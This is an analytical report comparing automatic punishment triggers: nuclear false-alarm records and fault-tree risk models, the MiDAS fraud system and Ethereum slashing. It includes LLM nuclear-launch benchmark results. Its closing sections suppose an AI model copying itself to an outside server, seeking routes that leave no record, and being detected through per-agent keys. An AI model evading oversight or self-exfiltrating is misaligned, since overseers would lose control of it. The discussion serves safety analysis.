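But a detonation can also be an accident. According to Podvig, Soviet leaders might have chosen not to respond to a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, assuming it was an accident. An automatic system can do the same only if its designers decide in advance how many explosions are too many to be accidental.

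## Counting false alarms and modelling accidental war

The famous false alarms are a few of the many warnings that American officers had to judge. The officers held a telephone conference whenever the warning system detected a possible attack, and counts of these conferences survive for 1977 to 1983. The counts allow a rough estimate of how often an automatic trigger would have fired. Researchers have also used them to model the risk that a false alarm will start a nuclear war.

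### The conference ladder

The conferences had three stages: missile display, threat assessment and missile attack. The last would have included the president. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, when sensors detected a launch, the Pentagon's command centre started a display conference with NORAD and SAC. Meanwhile, NORAD's command director contacted sensor sites around the world, then quickly told the others whether the missile threatened North America.

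The satellites compared their readings with the recorded infrared signatures of Soviet missiles, but other events in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar. Hart and Goldwater called it "a continuing problem" to make the system sensitive enough to catch every launch without overwhelming the crews with irrelevant data. In 1979 officers held 78 display conferences about possible threats to North America and 1,544 routine ones, for example after someone had repositioned a sensor. In the first half of 1980 they held 69 about possible threats and 2,159 routine ones, or about twelve a day in all.

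The Soviet training launches of March 1980 show what could lead to a threat assessment conference. Odom (1980) explained in a memo to Brzezinski, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, that launches from the Kuril Islands were not unusual. But this time the projected impact area of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

### How often each rung would have fired

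*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) gives yearly counts of conferences for 1977 to 1983, taken from 1980s studies. There were 999 display conferences in total, and the yearly counts, from lowest to highest, were 43, 70, 78, 149, 186, 218 and 255. The 78 matches the number of possible threats in 1979, so the series apparently leaves out the routine conferences. There were two threat assessment conferences in each of three years and none in the other four, and there were no missile attack conferences in the whole period.

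The table shows what would have happened if an automatic system had retaliated whenever officers reached a given stage. The last column assumes that alarms arrive independently at a constant average rate (a Poisson process).

| Stage that sets off retaliation | Firings in seven years | Average interval | Chance of ten years without firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference | 999 | 2.6 days | Practically zero |
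| Threat assessment conference | 6 | 14 months | About 1 in 5,000 |
| Missile attack conference | 0 | Unknown | Unknown |

The rate for the middle stage is about 0.86 firings a year. Six events are a small sample, and the true rate could plausibly have been as low as 0.31 a year. Even at that rate, the probability of ten years without a firing would have been only about 4 per cent. Ten quiet years would also have been unlikely if alarms cluster in bad years. If each year independently had a four-in-seven chance of being quiet, the proportion in the record, the probability of ten quiet years in a row would have been about one in 270.

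The middle stage, the threat assessment conference, is a looser trigger than the two-sensor rule. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, officers convene this conference when a second kind of sensor confirms the first. But Hart and Goldwater describe four actual conferences, and only the one about the Soviet launches of March 1980 could have met a two-sensor rule that took its data directly from the sensors.

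The descriptions leave two of the six conferences unexplained. A strict two-sensor trigger would therefore have fired at most three times in seven years, and perhaps never. At a rate of three firings in seven years, the chance of going ten years without one would be about 1 per cent. At a rate of one in seven years, it would be about 24 per cent. These odds are much better than those for the middle stage, but still poor for a system that starts a nuclear war.

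Barrett and colleagues know of no American missile attack conference in the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, but by the 3/n rule the true rate could still be as high as 8 per cent a year. At that rate, a system triggered by such a conference would have a 55 per cent chance of firing within ten years. The absence of conferences also reflects the judgement of NORAD's officers, who had to decide that a threat was serious before they called the president. A machine would need some other condition in place of that judgement, and the record does not show how often that condition would have been met.

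### Looser rules in a crisis

The counts come mostly from ordinary days, when NORAD required stronger evidence than it did in a crisis. According to Bruce Blair's account, quoted in the *Appendix and Supplement* to the same study, NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, meaning information about whether an attack was likely. Positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment that an attack was under way.

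On a calm day this amounted to a two-sensor rule, because intelligence gave no reason to expect an attack. When tension was high, though, intelligence already supplied one of the two indications. Blair saw a danger that a single false alarm from a satellite or radar could then supply the other and convince NORAD that an attack had begun.

Counting tension as evidence is partly justified, because an attack is more likely during a crisis and the base rate used in Bayes' rule should therefore be higher. But tension should get the same weight as a sensor only if it raises the odds of an attack just as much. An alarm from a sensor as good as the monitor in the earlier example multiplies the odds by about 1,000. If the risk of attack on an ordinary day were one in a million, the risk on a crisis day would have to be about one in a thousand for tension to deserve equal weight. Unlike radar, tension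 also cannot show that a particular flash was only sunlight.

NORAD also worried that saboteurs might disable a sensor just before an attack. According to Blair, it therefore treated an unexplained outage during a nuclear crisis as a positive indication of an attack. Like a dead-man trigger, this rule can turn an equipment failure into a false alarm. The overheated motor that cut SAC's lines in 1961 would have looked like an attack.

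Soviet and Russian procedures seem to have loosened in a similar way. Pavel Podvig's edited book on Russian nuclear forces, which the supplement also quotes, describes a switch to a "combat mode" in which satellites may matter less and an attack warning could rest on radar data alone. The criteria for identifying a target might then be stricter and the tracking time longer. Russian doctrine also allowed leaders to consider a first strike after an attack on key parts of the warning or command system.

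At the average rate for 1977 to 1983, a 30-day crisis would include about 12 display conferences on possible threats. The number would be about 4 at the lowest yearly rate and about 21 at the highest. According to Blair, any of these could have become a high-confidence warning if officers had failed to explain it in time.

The time available for a decision depends on the missile and on how much evidence the country requires before it considers a launch. Barrett and colleagues distinguish two forms of what this report calls launch on warning. The stricter form, launch under attack, requires both satellite and radar evidence. The looser form, the only one they call launch on warning, requires just one of the two. It leaves more time for a decision because there is no wait for the second sensor. Barrett and colleagues assume that both countries use the stricter form in calm periods and the looser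 one in a crisis.

The table gives their most likely values for the time left to make a decision. The last column is calculated from the model's assumption that officers need 3.5 minutes on average to explain a false alarm and that short times are more common than long ones. The chance that an alarm is still unexplained after w minutes is then e^(−w/3.5).

| Apparent attack | Decision time with two sensors | Decision time with one sensor | False alarms still unexplained with one sensor |
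|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles at the United States | 15.25 minutes | 20.25 minutes | 0.3% |
| Submarine missiles at the United States | None | 3.25 minutes | 40% |
| Land-based missiles at Russia | 11 minutes | 16 minutes | 1% |
| Submarine missiles at Russia | None | None | 100% |

Seventeen extra minutes to explain an alarm reduce the share of unexplained alarms in the United States from 40 per cent to 0.3 per cent. An automatic system that fired at once would lose this benefit for every kind of missile, because nobody would have time to explain any alarm.

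### A fault tree for accidental war

Barrett and colleagues combine these inputs to estimate the yearly probability of inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia. They define this as a war in which one country wrongly concludes that it is under attack and fires in what it believes is retaliation. The model excludes accidental launches and deliberate first strikes.

One model of accidental war uses a fault tree, a method engineers developed for systems such as nuclear power plants. It starts from the disaster and works back through the events that could cause it. The model adds the rates of causes that are each enough on their own, and multiplies the probabilities of conditions that must all hold. For example, a serious false alarm in a calm period leads to war only if officers promote it to a missile attack conference and the leaders then decide to launch.

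Let xᵢ be the yearly rate of one kind of false alarm, and let pᵢ₁, pᵢ₂ and so on be the probabilities of the further conditions it needs. The total rate of accidental war is

x = x₁p₁₁p₁₂… + x₂p₂₁p₂₂… + …

The probability of at least one such war in t years is then 1 − e^(−xt).

The tree has separate branches for calm periods and crises. In calm periods, a false alarm can lead to war only if it reaches a threat assessment conference. In a crisis, a display conference that officers cannot resolve in time can also lead to war. Both branches also include a nuclear terrorist attack that one country mistakes for an attack by the other. Since most inputs are uncertain, the computer draws each one at random from a range of plausible values, calculates the result and repeats this 10,000 times.

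The model's crisis frequency is based on an estimate by Martin Hellman, an engineer who has called for risk analysis of nuclear deterrence. The most likely value is one crisis in 50 years, which counts only the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the range is zero to three. The model assumes each crisis lasts between 13 and 30 days. These values give an average of about 14 hours of crisis a year.

Two of the probabilities concern events that have never happened, or for which hardly any cases exist. If something has failed to occur in n opportunities, and every probability seemed equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the distribution

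f(p) = (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ

Its average is 1/(n + 2), which is one half with no cases, one third with one case, and 1 per cent with 98 cases.

Barrett and colleagues apply this formula to the leaders' decision. For calm periods, they count the Norwegian rocket of 1995 as the only time a leader explicitly considered retaliating against a false warning. Boris Yeltsin did not launch, so the formula gives an average launch probability of one third. They found no such case during a crisis, so the probability there is one half. Both estimates reflect the scarcity of historical cases rather than observed launch rates.

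Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used the nuclear briefcase in response to the 1995 rocket. If he is right, the incident was less dangerous than most accounts suggest, but it also no longer counts as a case in which a leader declined to retaliate. Removing it would raise the model's average launch probability in calm periods from one third to one half.

### What the model finds

The average estimate is a 2 per cent chance of accidental nuclear war per year, and the median is 0.9 per cent. Nine-tenths of the simulated values fall between 0.02 and 7 per cent. The average is more than twice the median because a few very high values raise it.

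In a second version of the model, leaders never believe a warning in a calm period. The average risk is then 1 per cent a year and the median 0.3 per cent, with 90 per cent of values between 0.001 and 5 per cent. Calm periods and crises therefore each account for about half of the average risk in the main version. Because crises take up only 14 hours a year, an hour of crisis is about 600 times as dangerous as an hour of calm.

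The risk from calm periods can be roughly reproduced. If each country has 0.86 serious false alarms a year, the two together had about 63 between 1975 and 2012. If nobody promoted any of them, the formula gives a promotion probability of about 1.5 per cent. Multiplying the combined 1.7 alarms a year by 1.5 per cent and by one third gives a yearly risk of about 0.9 per cent, close to half of the published average.

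In this simplified version, the number of false alarms hardly affects the estimated yearly risk. Halving the number would halve the estimated rate of false alarms, but it would also halve the number of chances to see officers reject one. The estimated promotion probability would therefore almost double, and the yearly risk would fall only from 0.87 to 0.85 per cent. Barrett and colleagues report a weaker form of this effect in the full model, where fewer false alarms reduce the risk by less than one would expect. The calm estimate depends mainly on the 37 years without a war and on the one-third probability that a leader would launch.

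With the same figures, if a machine always launched once officers had confirmed an attack, the final probability would rise to one. The risk would triple in calm periods and double in crises, raising the average from about 2 to about 5 per cent a year. If the machine also replaced the officers and fired at every threat assessment conference, it would fire about 1.7 times a year. Almost all the protection in the model comes from officers rejecting false alarms before they reach a leader, which has some support in the record, while the protection from the leader's own decision is an assumption.

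Terrorism causes very few of the convincing false warnings in the model. A survey by Senator Richard Lugar asked national security experts how likely a nuclear attack somewhere in the world was within ten years. The most common answer was about 5 per cent, and 79 per cent of respondents thought that terrorists would be responsible. The model multiplies the risk of an attack by the chances that it would hit Russia or the United States, resemble a missile attack and convince senior officers. The median rate of convincing false warnings from terrorism is 0.0006 a year, against 0.01 from ordinary false alarms. In the version where only crises are dangerous, the rate from terrorism falls below one in a million a year.

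That last figure is so low because the model assumes that an attack would coincide with a crisis only by chance. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that terrorists who wanted to start a war could wait for a crisis. For such an attacker, the crisis branch would be about 600 times as likely.

They also tested two ways to reduce the risk. One is to keep missile submarines so far from the other country's coast that their missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones. The other, which Podvig proposed, is to take forces off alert part of the time without letting the opponent know when. The table gives the median yearly risk for each.

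| Measure | Main version | Only crises are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| One country moves its submarines | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Both countries move their submarines | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| One country is off alert half the time | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Both countries are off alert half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Moving the submarines works better than lowering the alert level because it gives officers time to explain false alarms when the evidence rules are loosest. Lowering the alert level only removes the danger for part of the time. Both measures also have risks. A country that trusted its opponent's submarines to stay away would be more exposed to a surprise attack from close range, and a country that learned to detect its opponent's alert level could strike when the forces were off alert.

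### How much the estimates prove

No accidental war occurred between 1975 and 2012, but this rules out only very high estimates of the annual risk. Barrett and colleagues calculate that it would be reasonable to reject a model whose best estimate is above 8 per cent a year. At 2 per cent a year, the chance of no war in those 37 years is just under half. Barrett and colleagues warn readers to give less weight to the exact values than to the ranges and the comparisons between measures.

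Hellman estimated that deterrence between the United States and Russia fails at a rate of about 1 per cent a year, close to the median in Barrett and colleagues' model. This agreement supports the model less than it seems to. Hellman's figure covers nuclear war from all causes, so the two estimates measure different things. Barrett and colleagues also took their frequency of crises from him, so if that frequency is wrong, both estimates are wrong in the same direction.

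Wallace, Crissey and Sennott had asked a narrower question in *Accidental Nuclear War* (1986). According to Barrett and colleagues, they estimated how likely it was that, during a crisis, a serious false alarm would still be unresolved when leaders had to decide. They did not estimate how often crises occur, so their result is not a yearly risk of war. The later model takes from their study its decision times and the assumption that the two countries' warning systems work in much the same way.

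The counts of false alarms come from only seven years. This is the oldest problem with the inputs and the hardest to fix, because NORAD has published no such figures since the mid-1980s. Any update to the estimate using American data still has to start from the same seven years, although the sensors, computers and procedures have since changed. Surprising errors have continued, as in October 2010, when controllers lost contact with 50 American nuclear missiles for 45 minutes.

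Most inputs in the model are also independent of each other, but in reality a crisis might produce more unusual signals, more tired crews and leaders who are quicker to believe a warning. The faulty chip of June 1980 produced two alarms in four days, which would be unusual for independent events. Such connections could make the real risk higher than the model's estimate, as could kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. However, the broad ranges for unknown probabilities probably make some inputs too high, and Barrett and colleagues think these include the estimates for crises and terrorism.

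The chance that a leader would retaliate against a convincing false warning is still the least certain input. The risk is proportional to this probability, so lowering it from one third to 1 per cent would cut the estimate for calm periods to about 0.03 per cent a year. Seven years of conference records do not establish this probability, because no American warning got as far as the president's decision.

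### Would a person act on a false warning?

Researchers also study this step through experiments. The most realistic is the Nuclear Biscuit, named after the card that carries an American president's authentication codes. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (SGS) describes it as a virtual-reality simulation by the political scientist Sharon Weiner and the researcher Moritz Kütt. A participant plays the president, receives warnings of an incoming strike and has about 15 minutes to decide whether to launch land-based missiles before the attack destroys them.

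Between September and December 2021, Weiner and Kütt ran one experiment and two controlled observations with Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington to examine which retaliatory options people considered valid and what information and advice they relied on. *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025) contains transcripts of the participants' actions and follow-up interviews. Weiner and Kütt concluded that a president facing an incoming strike may well not behave as basic rational decision theory predicts.

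This finding makes it harder to argue that leaders would hold back because retaliating against an uncertain warning is irrational. But it does not establish the missing probability, since people can act irrationally either by launching too readily or by failing to launch.

A survey experiment by Weiner suggests that the probability may depend on how advisers present the choice. In Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*, she explains that more people declined to launch when the list of options included not launching. Some of them would otherwise have chosen the attack with the fewest deaths. The Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* adds that, without this option on the list, most people chose some form of retaliation, even if they felt deeply uneasy about it.

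The psychologist Paul Slovic and Daniel Post, a former nuclear strike adviser, found a similar effect when they asked Americans about using a nuclear weapon against Iran to save American troops. More people chose a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians when the alternatives were no strike and a strike that would kill two million than when the only alternative was no strike. Shops use the same effect when they put an overpriced product next to the one they want to sell. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, a 2026 article on the psychology of nuclear strategy, extends this concern from consumers to military and civilian leaders.

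If leaders respond like the people in Slovic and Post's surveys, the officer who writes the list of options partly determines how likely those leaders are to retaliate. A model that uses one fixed launch probability leaves out this effect. However, the survey respondents were deciding whether a nuclear strike was worth the lives lost, and did not have to judge whether a warning was true.

An experiment by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), comes closer to that judgement. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course on how a warning system works might therefore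 make an officer trust it more than he should. But mistakes in a survey have no consequences, and an officer who knows that a mistake could start a nuclear war may be much more careful.

Researchers have also tested language models as the decision-maker. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) compares how often models chose to launch in three scenarios, called desperate, balanced and dominant. Each model ran each scenario 30 times in each of four languages. The table shows the share of English and Japanese runs that ended in a launch for four of the models.

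| Model | Desperate, English / Japanese | Balanced, English / Japanese | Dominant, English / Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% / 0% | 33% / 0% | 7% / 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |

Five other models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, launched in nearly every condition in all four languages. The differences between models were larger than most differences between scenarios. In the balanced scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English, while Gemini Pro 3.1 always did. A government that automated this decision would therefore determine much of the outcome by choosing the model. Translating the scenario into Japanese also changed some models' decisions considerably, which is a concern for anyone planning to test a system in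 one language and use it in another.

These launch rates vary by scenario and language, not by whether a warning was real, so they are not false-positive rates. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers a wider set of decisions, including proliferation and arms control, but making those decisions is also different from recognising a false alarm.

To measure the missing step, researchers would have to give people or models real and false warnings that look equally convincing at first, and count the launches after each. Participants would also need a way to check the warnings, such as calling a radar site, since this is how officers caught the errors of 1979 and 1980. The share of participants who launched after a false warning could then replace the one third and one half in the model. That share would still be an uncertain guide to how human leaders would act, because volunteers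 in a simulation don't believe that millions of people will die if they are wrong.

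## Automatic penalties in civilian use

No country has ever retaliated automatically with nuclear weapons, so nobody knows how often such a system would err. Some civilian systems do punish automatically, and their errors are on record. Between 2013 and 2015, a computer system in Michigan inferred unemployment fraud from records that did not match, accused tens of thousands of people and pursued them for penalties. Ethereum, a network of computers that keeps the accounts of a digital currency called ether, instead checks a signed proof that a participant's software has signed contradictory messages before it takes the participant's money.

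### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) on 1 October 2013. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes the system's design in detail. A contractor had recommended automation because staff were reluctant to find fraud, which they saw as "too punitive on the claimant". Strategists give much the same reason for automating nuclear retaliation.

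Under Michigan law, fraud means an overpayment caused by an intentional and material misrepresentation or omission. MiDAS looked for it as follows:

1. It compared benefit claims with the quarterly wages that employers reported. If an employer had not broken the wages down by week, MiDAS spread them evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks.
2. If a claimant appeared to have earned wages in a quarter in which they also drew benefits, it flagged the claim. It then sent a questionnaire asking whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits.
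3. Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 days by post. Silence counted as intentional fraud. So did some of the multiple-choice answers, such as "I needed the money", even from people who denied giving false information on purpose.
4. MiDAS sent notices demanding repayment, a penalty of two to four times the overpayment, and interest of 1 per cent a month.
5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days and did not pay, MiDAS issued orders to seize tax refunds. If that did not cover the debt, the agency took money from the claimant's wages.

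The first step could flag a worker who had done nothing wrong. Suppose she earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses her job and draws benefits for the other seven. MiDAS would spread her earnings evenly and record $500 for every week, so she would seem to have hidden wages in all seven weeks she drew benefits. One plaintiff, Khadija Cole, received a notice stating that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks. The agency demanded $4,706 for those weeks and a penalty of $18,824. Cole later admitted fraud in a bankruptcy settlement, so her case illustrates the method but does not establish that she was innocent.

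The third step worked like a dead-man trigger, since a missing reply set off the punishment. Claimants had many innocent reasons for not replying. MiDAS reviewed claims up to six years old, so it sent questionnaires to people who had long since stopped drawing benefits and had no reason to check their online accounts. The emails telling them to log in did not mention fraud. When letters came back as undeliverable, MiDAS kept sending more to the same addresses. The US Department of Labor found that most of the intentional-fraud cases it reviewed rested on an unreturned questionnaire.

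It is disputed how much of this happened without people. The lawsuit originally alleged that no human took part in the fraud findings, according to Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). The plaintiffs later dropped that claim and argued that human oversight was cursory. Staff could do every stage except generating the questionnaire, but they decided cases using the same decision trees as the computer. The agency once estimated that only about 15 per cent of the findings might count as "auto-adjudicated", as an earlier lawsuit used the term. In its final review, it classed 64 per cent of the cases as resolved by the computer.

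### What the reviews found

The best-known figure for MiDAS's error rate, 93 per cent, comes from a partial review in 2016. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that review when 53,633 cases were thought to be at issue. The figure is based on 22,427 cases the agency had reviewed, of which it found no fraud in 20,965 (Michigan Building Trades, 2017).

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the final results in August 2017 in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The table's overall figure uses the total of 43,928 reversals reported by the Small Business Association of Michigan.

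| Cases | Number reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review, 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Final review, resolved by the computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final review, started by the computer and referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Final review, all cases | 62,784 | 70% |

For automated decisions, 85 per cent is the better figure because it covers many more cases. The final review covered 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people. The district court put the number of individuals at 67,740, but it was probably counting cases, because that figure is one more than the total of the reviewed cases and another 4,955 that had gone through appeals.

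About 15 per cent of the alarms in the automated decisions were therefore real. The false-positive rate is unknown, because calculating it would require the number of honest people whose records MiDAS checked but did not flag.

A reversal also did not always mean the claimant had been paid correctly. The agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. This is plausible, because mistakes on forms are common. In Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*, the law professor Michele Gilman attributes most overpayments to errors by workers or employers. In these cases, MiDAS had detected a real overpayment but wrongly classified it as fraud.

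Earlier figures suggest that the evidence for the overpayments was often weak too. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency reported on cases in which staff had played some part. Reliance on averaged wages accounted for 72 per cent of the reversals, and the agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Examiners also overturned every finding that rested on a claimant's silence. Some of the claimants may have committed fraud that the agency could no longer prove, so the reversal rate may overstate how many were innocent.

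The results may also be biased in the opposite direction, because the agency was reviewing its own decisions. Judges upheld only 8 per cent of the findings of misrepresentation that came before them, according to a state audit reported by the television station FOX 17 (2016). But people with a strong case are more likely to appeal, so this figure probably exaggerates the overall error rate.

The lower reversal rate for cases referred to investigators suggests that human review helped, but the two groups may have differed in other ways, and the investigators' cases still had a reversal rate of 44 per cent. A person who applies the machine's rules to the machine's data is unlikely to notice errors in either.

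### Ten years of correction

An appeal did not always delay the penalty. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency seized his tax refund in June 2015 while his protest was unresolved. In September it declared its findings "null and void", and later returned the money.

The agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015, four months after the first federal lawsuit, but the debts remained, and it was still taking money from one plaintiff's wages in 2016. In January 2017 a federal judge ordered the agency to stop collecting on the disputed findings until staff had reviewed and affirmed each one, the Associated Press (2017) reported. The agency settled that lawsuit the next month, agreeing to send fraud findings by post as well as email and to delay collection during appeals (*Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement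 in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). When the review ended that August, the agency was refunding $20.8 million.

Compensation took much longer. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could sue the state for damages if it had taken their property without due process, meaning adequate notice and a chance to be heard. For this ruling, the court assumed that the allegations were true. The state then settled for $20 million, and the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval in January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS began. An earlier ruling had limited the case to people who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* reports that 8,205 people were eligible and 3,206 of them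 filed claims.

Claims against the individuals and companies involved achieved less. In 2020 the district court found strong evidence that MiDAS's procedures "failed to satisfy rudimentary due process requirements", but it did not let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected because the system's errors were too varied for a single trial. Some people had received confusing notices, others had received none, and others had lost through wage averaging. A federal appeals court later granted immunity to two of the agency's supervisors in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, published by FindLaw, reasoning that no earlier case had clearly established that such notices and appeals were inadequate. The last four plaintiffs settled with the contractors for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*.

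Wrongful penalties also brought the state money. Michigan Public reported that the fund for unemployment penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that legislators had just used $10 million of it to help balance the budget. Michigan therefore had a financial reason not to correct its errors, whereas a nuclear power that retaliates by mistake harms itself.

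### Slashing on Ethereum

Ethereum relies on validators, programs that propose new blocks of transactions and vote on which to accept. Their owners deposit ether as security. A validator that breaks certain rules loses part of its deposit and has to leave the network, a punishment called slashing. According to *Part 2* of eth2book.info's technical guide to Ethereum, the offences are proposing two different blocks for the same position in the chain and casting contradictory votes. Two votes contradict each other if they back different outcomes in the same round, or if one spans and overrides the other.

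Each validator signs its messages with a secret key. Anyone can check a signature with the matching public key, but nobody can feasibly produce one without the secret key. Two contradictory messages signed with the same key are therefore complete proof of the offence, and every computer on the network can verify them without relying on indirect evidence such as a flash of light or a quarterly wage.

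This precision matters because there are so many checks. Each validator votes about every six and a half minutes, so a million validators cast about 225 million votes a day. If the monitor from the earlier examples checked these votes and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would raise 225,000 false alarms a day. Ethereum slashed only several hundred validators out of more than a million between 2020 and September 2025.

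A forger would have to steal the owner's signing key, which is much harder than planting a false news story for trading programs to act on. But a thief who succeeded could get the owner punished by signing two contradictory votes, because the signatures show only which key was used, not who used it.

The penalty also depends on how many others offend at about the same time. Each slashed validator first loses a small amount. About 18 days later, the network adds up the deposits of all validators slashed in the 18 days before and after the offence. If these come to S, and all deposits on the network come to T, the offender loses a further share of its deposit:

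further share lost = 3S / T, up to the whole deposit

Each offender loses another 3 per cent of its deposit if the offenders together hold 1 per cent of all deposits, and loses everything if they hold a third. The threshold is a third because the network can confirm two conflicting histories only if at least that share of the deposits backs contradictory votes. A lone offender is probably careless and can do little damage, but a third of the network offending together could destroy confidence in the currency.

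The weakness of this rule is that many validators can also offend together by accident, because of a shared fault such as a bug in widely used software, and their owners would then pay the highest penalty. The rule does give owners a reason to choose less common software, which makes one bug less likely to affect everyone. An AI developer that scaled penalties in the same way would face a severe version of this problem, because thousands of copies of one model can make the same mistake at once.

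### The slashings of September 2025

On 10 September 2025, Ethereum slashed 40 validators in less than two hours. All of them used SSV Network, a service that divides the work of running a validator among several operators. SSV Network's *Post-Mortem* (2025) reports that Ethereum slashed one validator first and the other 39 about an hour and a half later. Those 39 belonged to a company called Ankr, which found that it had accidentally started a second copy of them during maintenance. Both copies voted with the same keys, and their votes did not always match.

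CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* put one validator's loss at 0.3 ether, then worth about $1,300, and the total at perhaps $52,000. The extra penalty for validators punished at the same time added almost nothing, since with a million equal deposits, each of 39 offenders would lose only about a further 0.01 per cent of its deposit.

SSV Network could not establish what had happened to the single validator. Its records showed only one of the two signatures the network had received, so it concluded that the other came from outside its system. The trade publication Unlock Blockchain also blames another company, Allnodes, for accidentally creating duplicates while moving validators. SSV Network had an interest in clearing its own software. EthStaker's *Mass Slashing Event 10 Sep 2025* (2025) also faults operators but refers readers to SSV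 Network's account for the details. Ankr's admission is stronger evidence because it was against the company's interest. At least 39 of the 40 slashings therefore punished a mistake.

Slashing may still work as a deterrent, because if the threat had deterred every deliberate attack, only mistakes would be left to punish.

### Proof of the act and proof of intent

Ethereum's trigger worked correctly on 10 September, because Ankr's validators had signed contradictory votes. According to the agency, most of the people whom Michigan cleared had been overpaid. Both systems punished people for accidents, but only Michigan's punishments count as false alarms, because Michigan's law required intent, which MiDAS could not detect. Ethereum's rule makes the contradictory signatures themselves the offence.

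A designer can therefore bring the false-alarm rate close to zero by punishing only what a machine can verify. Accidents still happen, but punishing them no longer counts as an error. Whether this is fair depends largely on whether the punished party could have prevented the accident. Ankr could have prevented its accident by keeping only one copy of each key active. A Michigan worker could not make her employer report wages by week or answer a questionnaire she never saw.

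### Limits of the comparison with AI

Both systems took money, which can be returned, but a refund does not undo a bankruptcy. Three of the five plaintiffs in one Michigan lawsuit had filed for bankruptcy by the end of 2016, with the agency's claims among their debts. Deleting an AI model that has no backup would be even harder to remedy. Ethereum offers no appeal, which is tolerable when the proof is conclusive and the usual loss is small. Michigan offered several levels of appeal, but many people learned of the accusation only after the deadline. An AI system that has lost its computing power can appeal only if somebody does so on its behalf.

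The record of slashing is also a poor guide to how an opponent would adapt. An attacker on Ethereum has to publish the evidence against itself, because contradictory votes can do harm only if other computers receive them. An AI model that copies itself to an outside server doesn't have to publish anything, and if it knew the trigger, it could look for a route that left no record. The people MiDAS checked had little opportunity to hide their actions in a similar way.

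A developer could still borrow part of Ethereum's method by giving each AI agent its own key and treating two active copies with the same key as proof that the agent had copied itself. The signatures would be hard to forge, but people could create the same evidence by accident, as Ankr's technicians did during routine maintenance.

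## Forged and provoked triggers

An outsider could deliberately create the kind of proof of an offence that Ankr's technicians created by accident. If the system retaliates automatically, the outsider needs no weapons, because its retaliation does the damage. The outsider can forge the evidence, provoke the accused into committing the offence, or cut the signal that a dead-man trigger depends on.

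| Route | Who might gain | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Forging the evidence | A rival of the accused, a group that wants two states at war, or a criminal who profits from the reaction | A sensor, the link that carries its data, or a source that the owner trusts |
| Provoking the act | An enemy or competitor of the accused, including another AI system, or a thief who wants someone else blamed | Anything that the accused reads or responds to |
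| Cutting the signal | An enemy of the accused, or anyone who wants to discredit the retaliation system | The communication link, or the program that sends the signal |

### Catalytic war

A catalytic war is one that a third party deliberately starts between two others. The idea dates from the Cold War, when many considered it unworkable (Johnson, 2021, *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*). To convince Washington that the Soviets had attacked, a third country would have needed a missile and a plausible place to fire it from, and it would have risked destruction if the Americans found out.

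Johnson argues that digital technology makes catalytic war more practical. A terrorist group might now find it easier to provoke two nuclear powers into fighting than to obtain a bomb. The fault-tree model of accidental war leaves this out because it includes only terrorists who explode a nuclear weapon.

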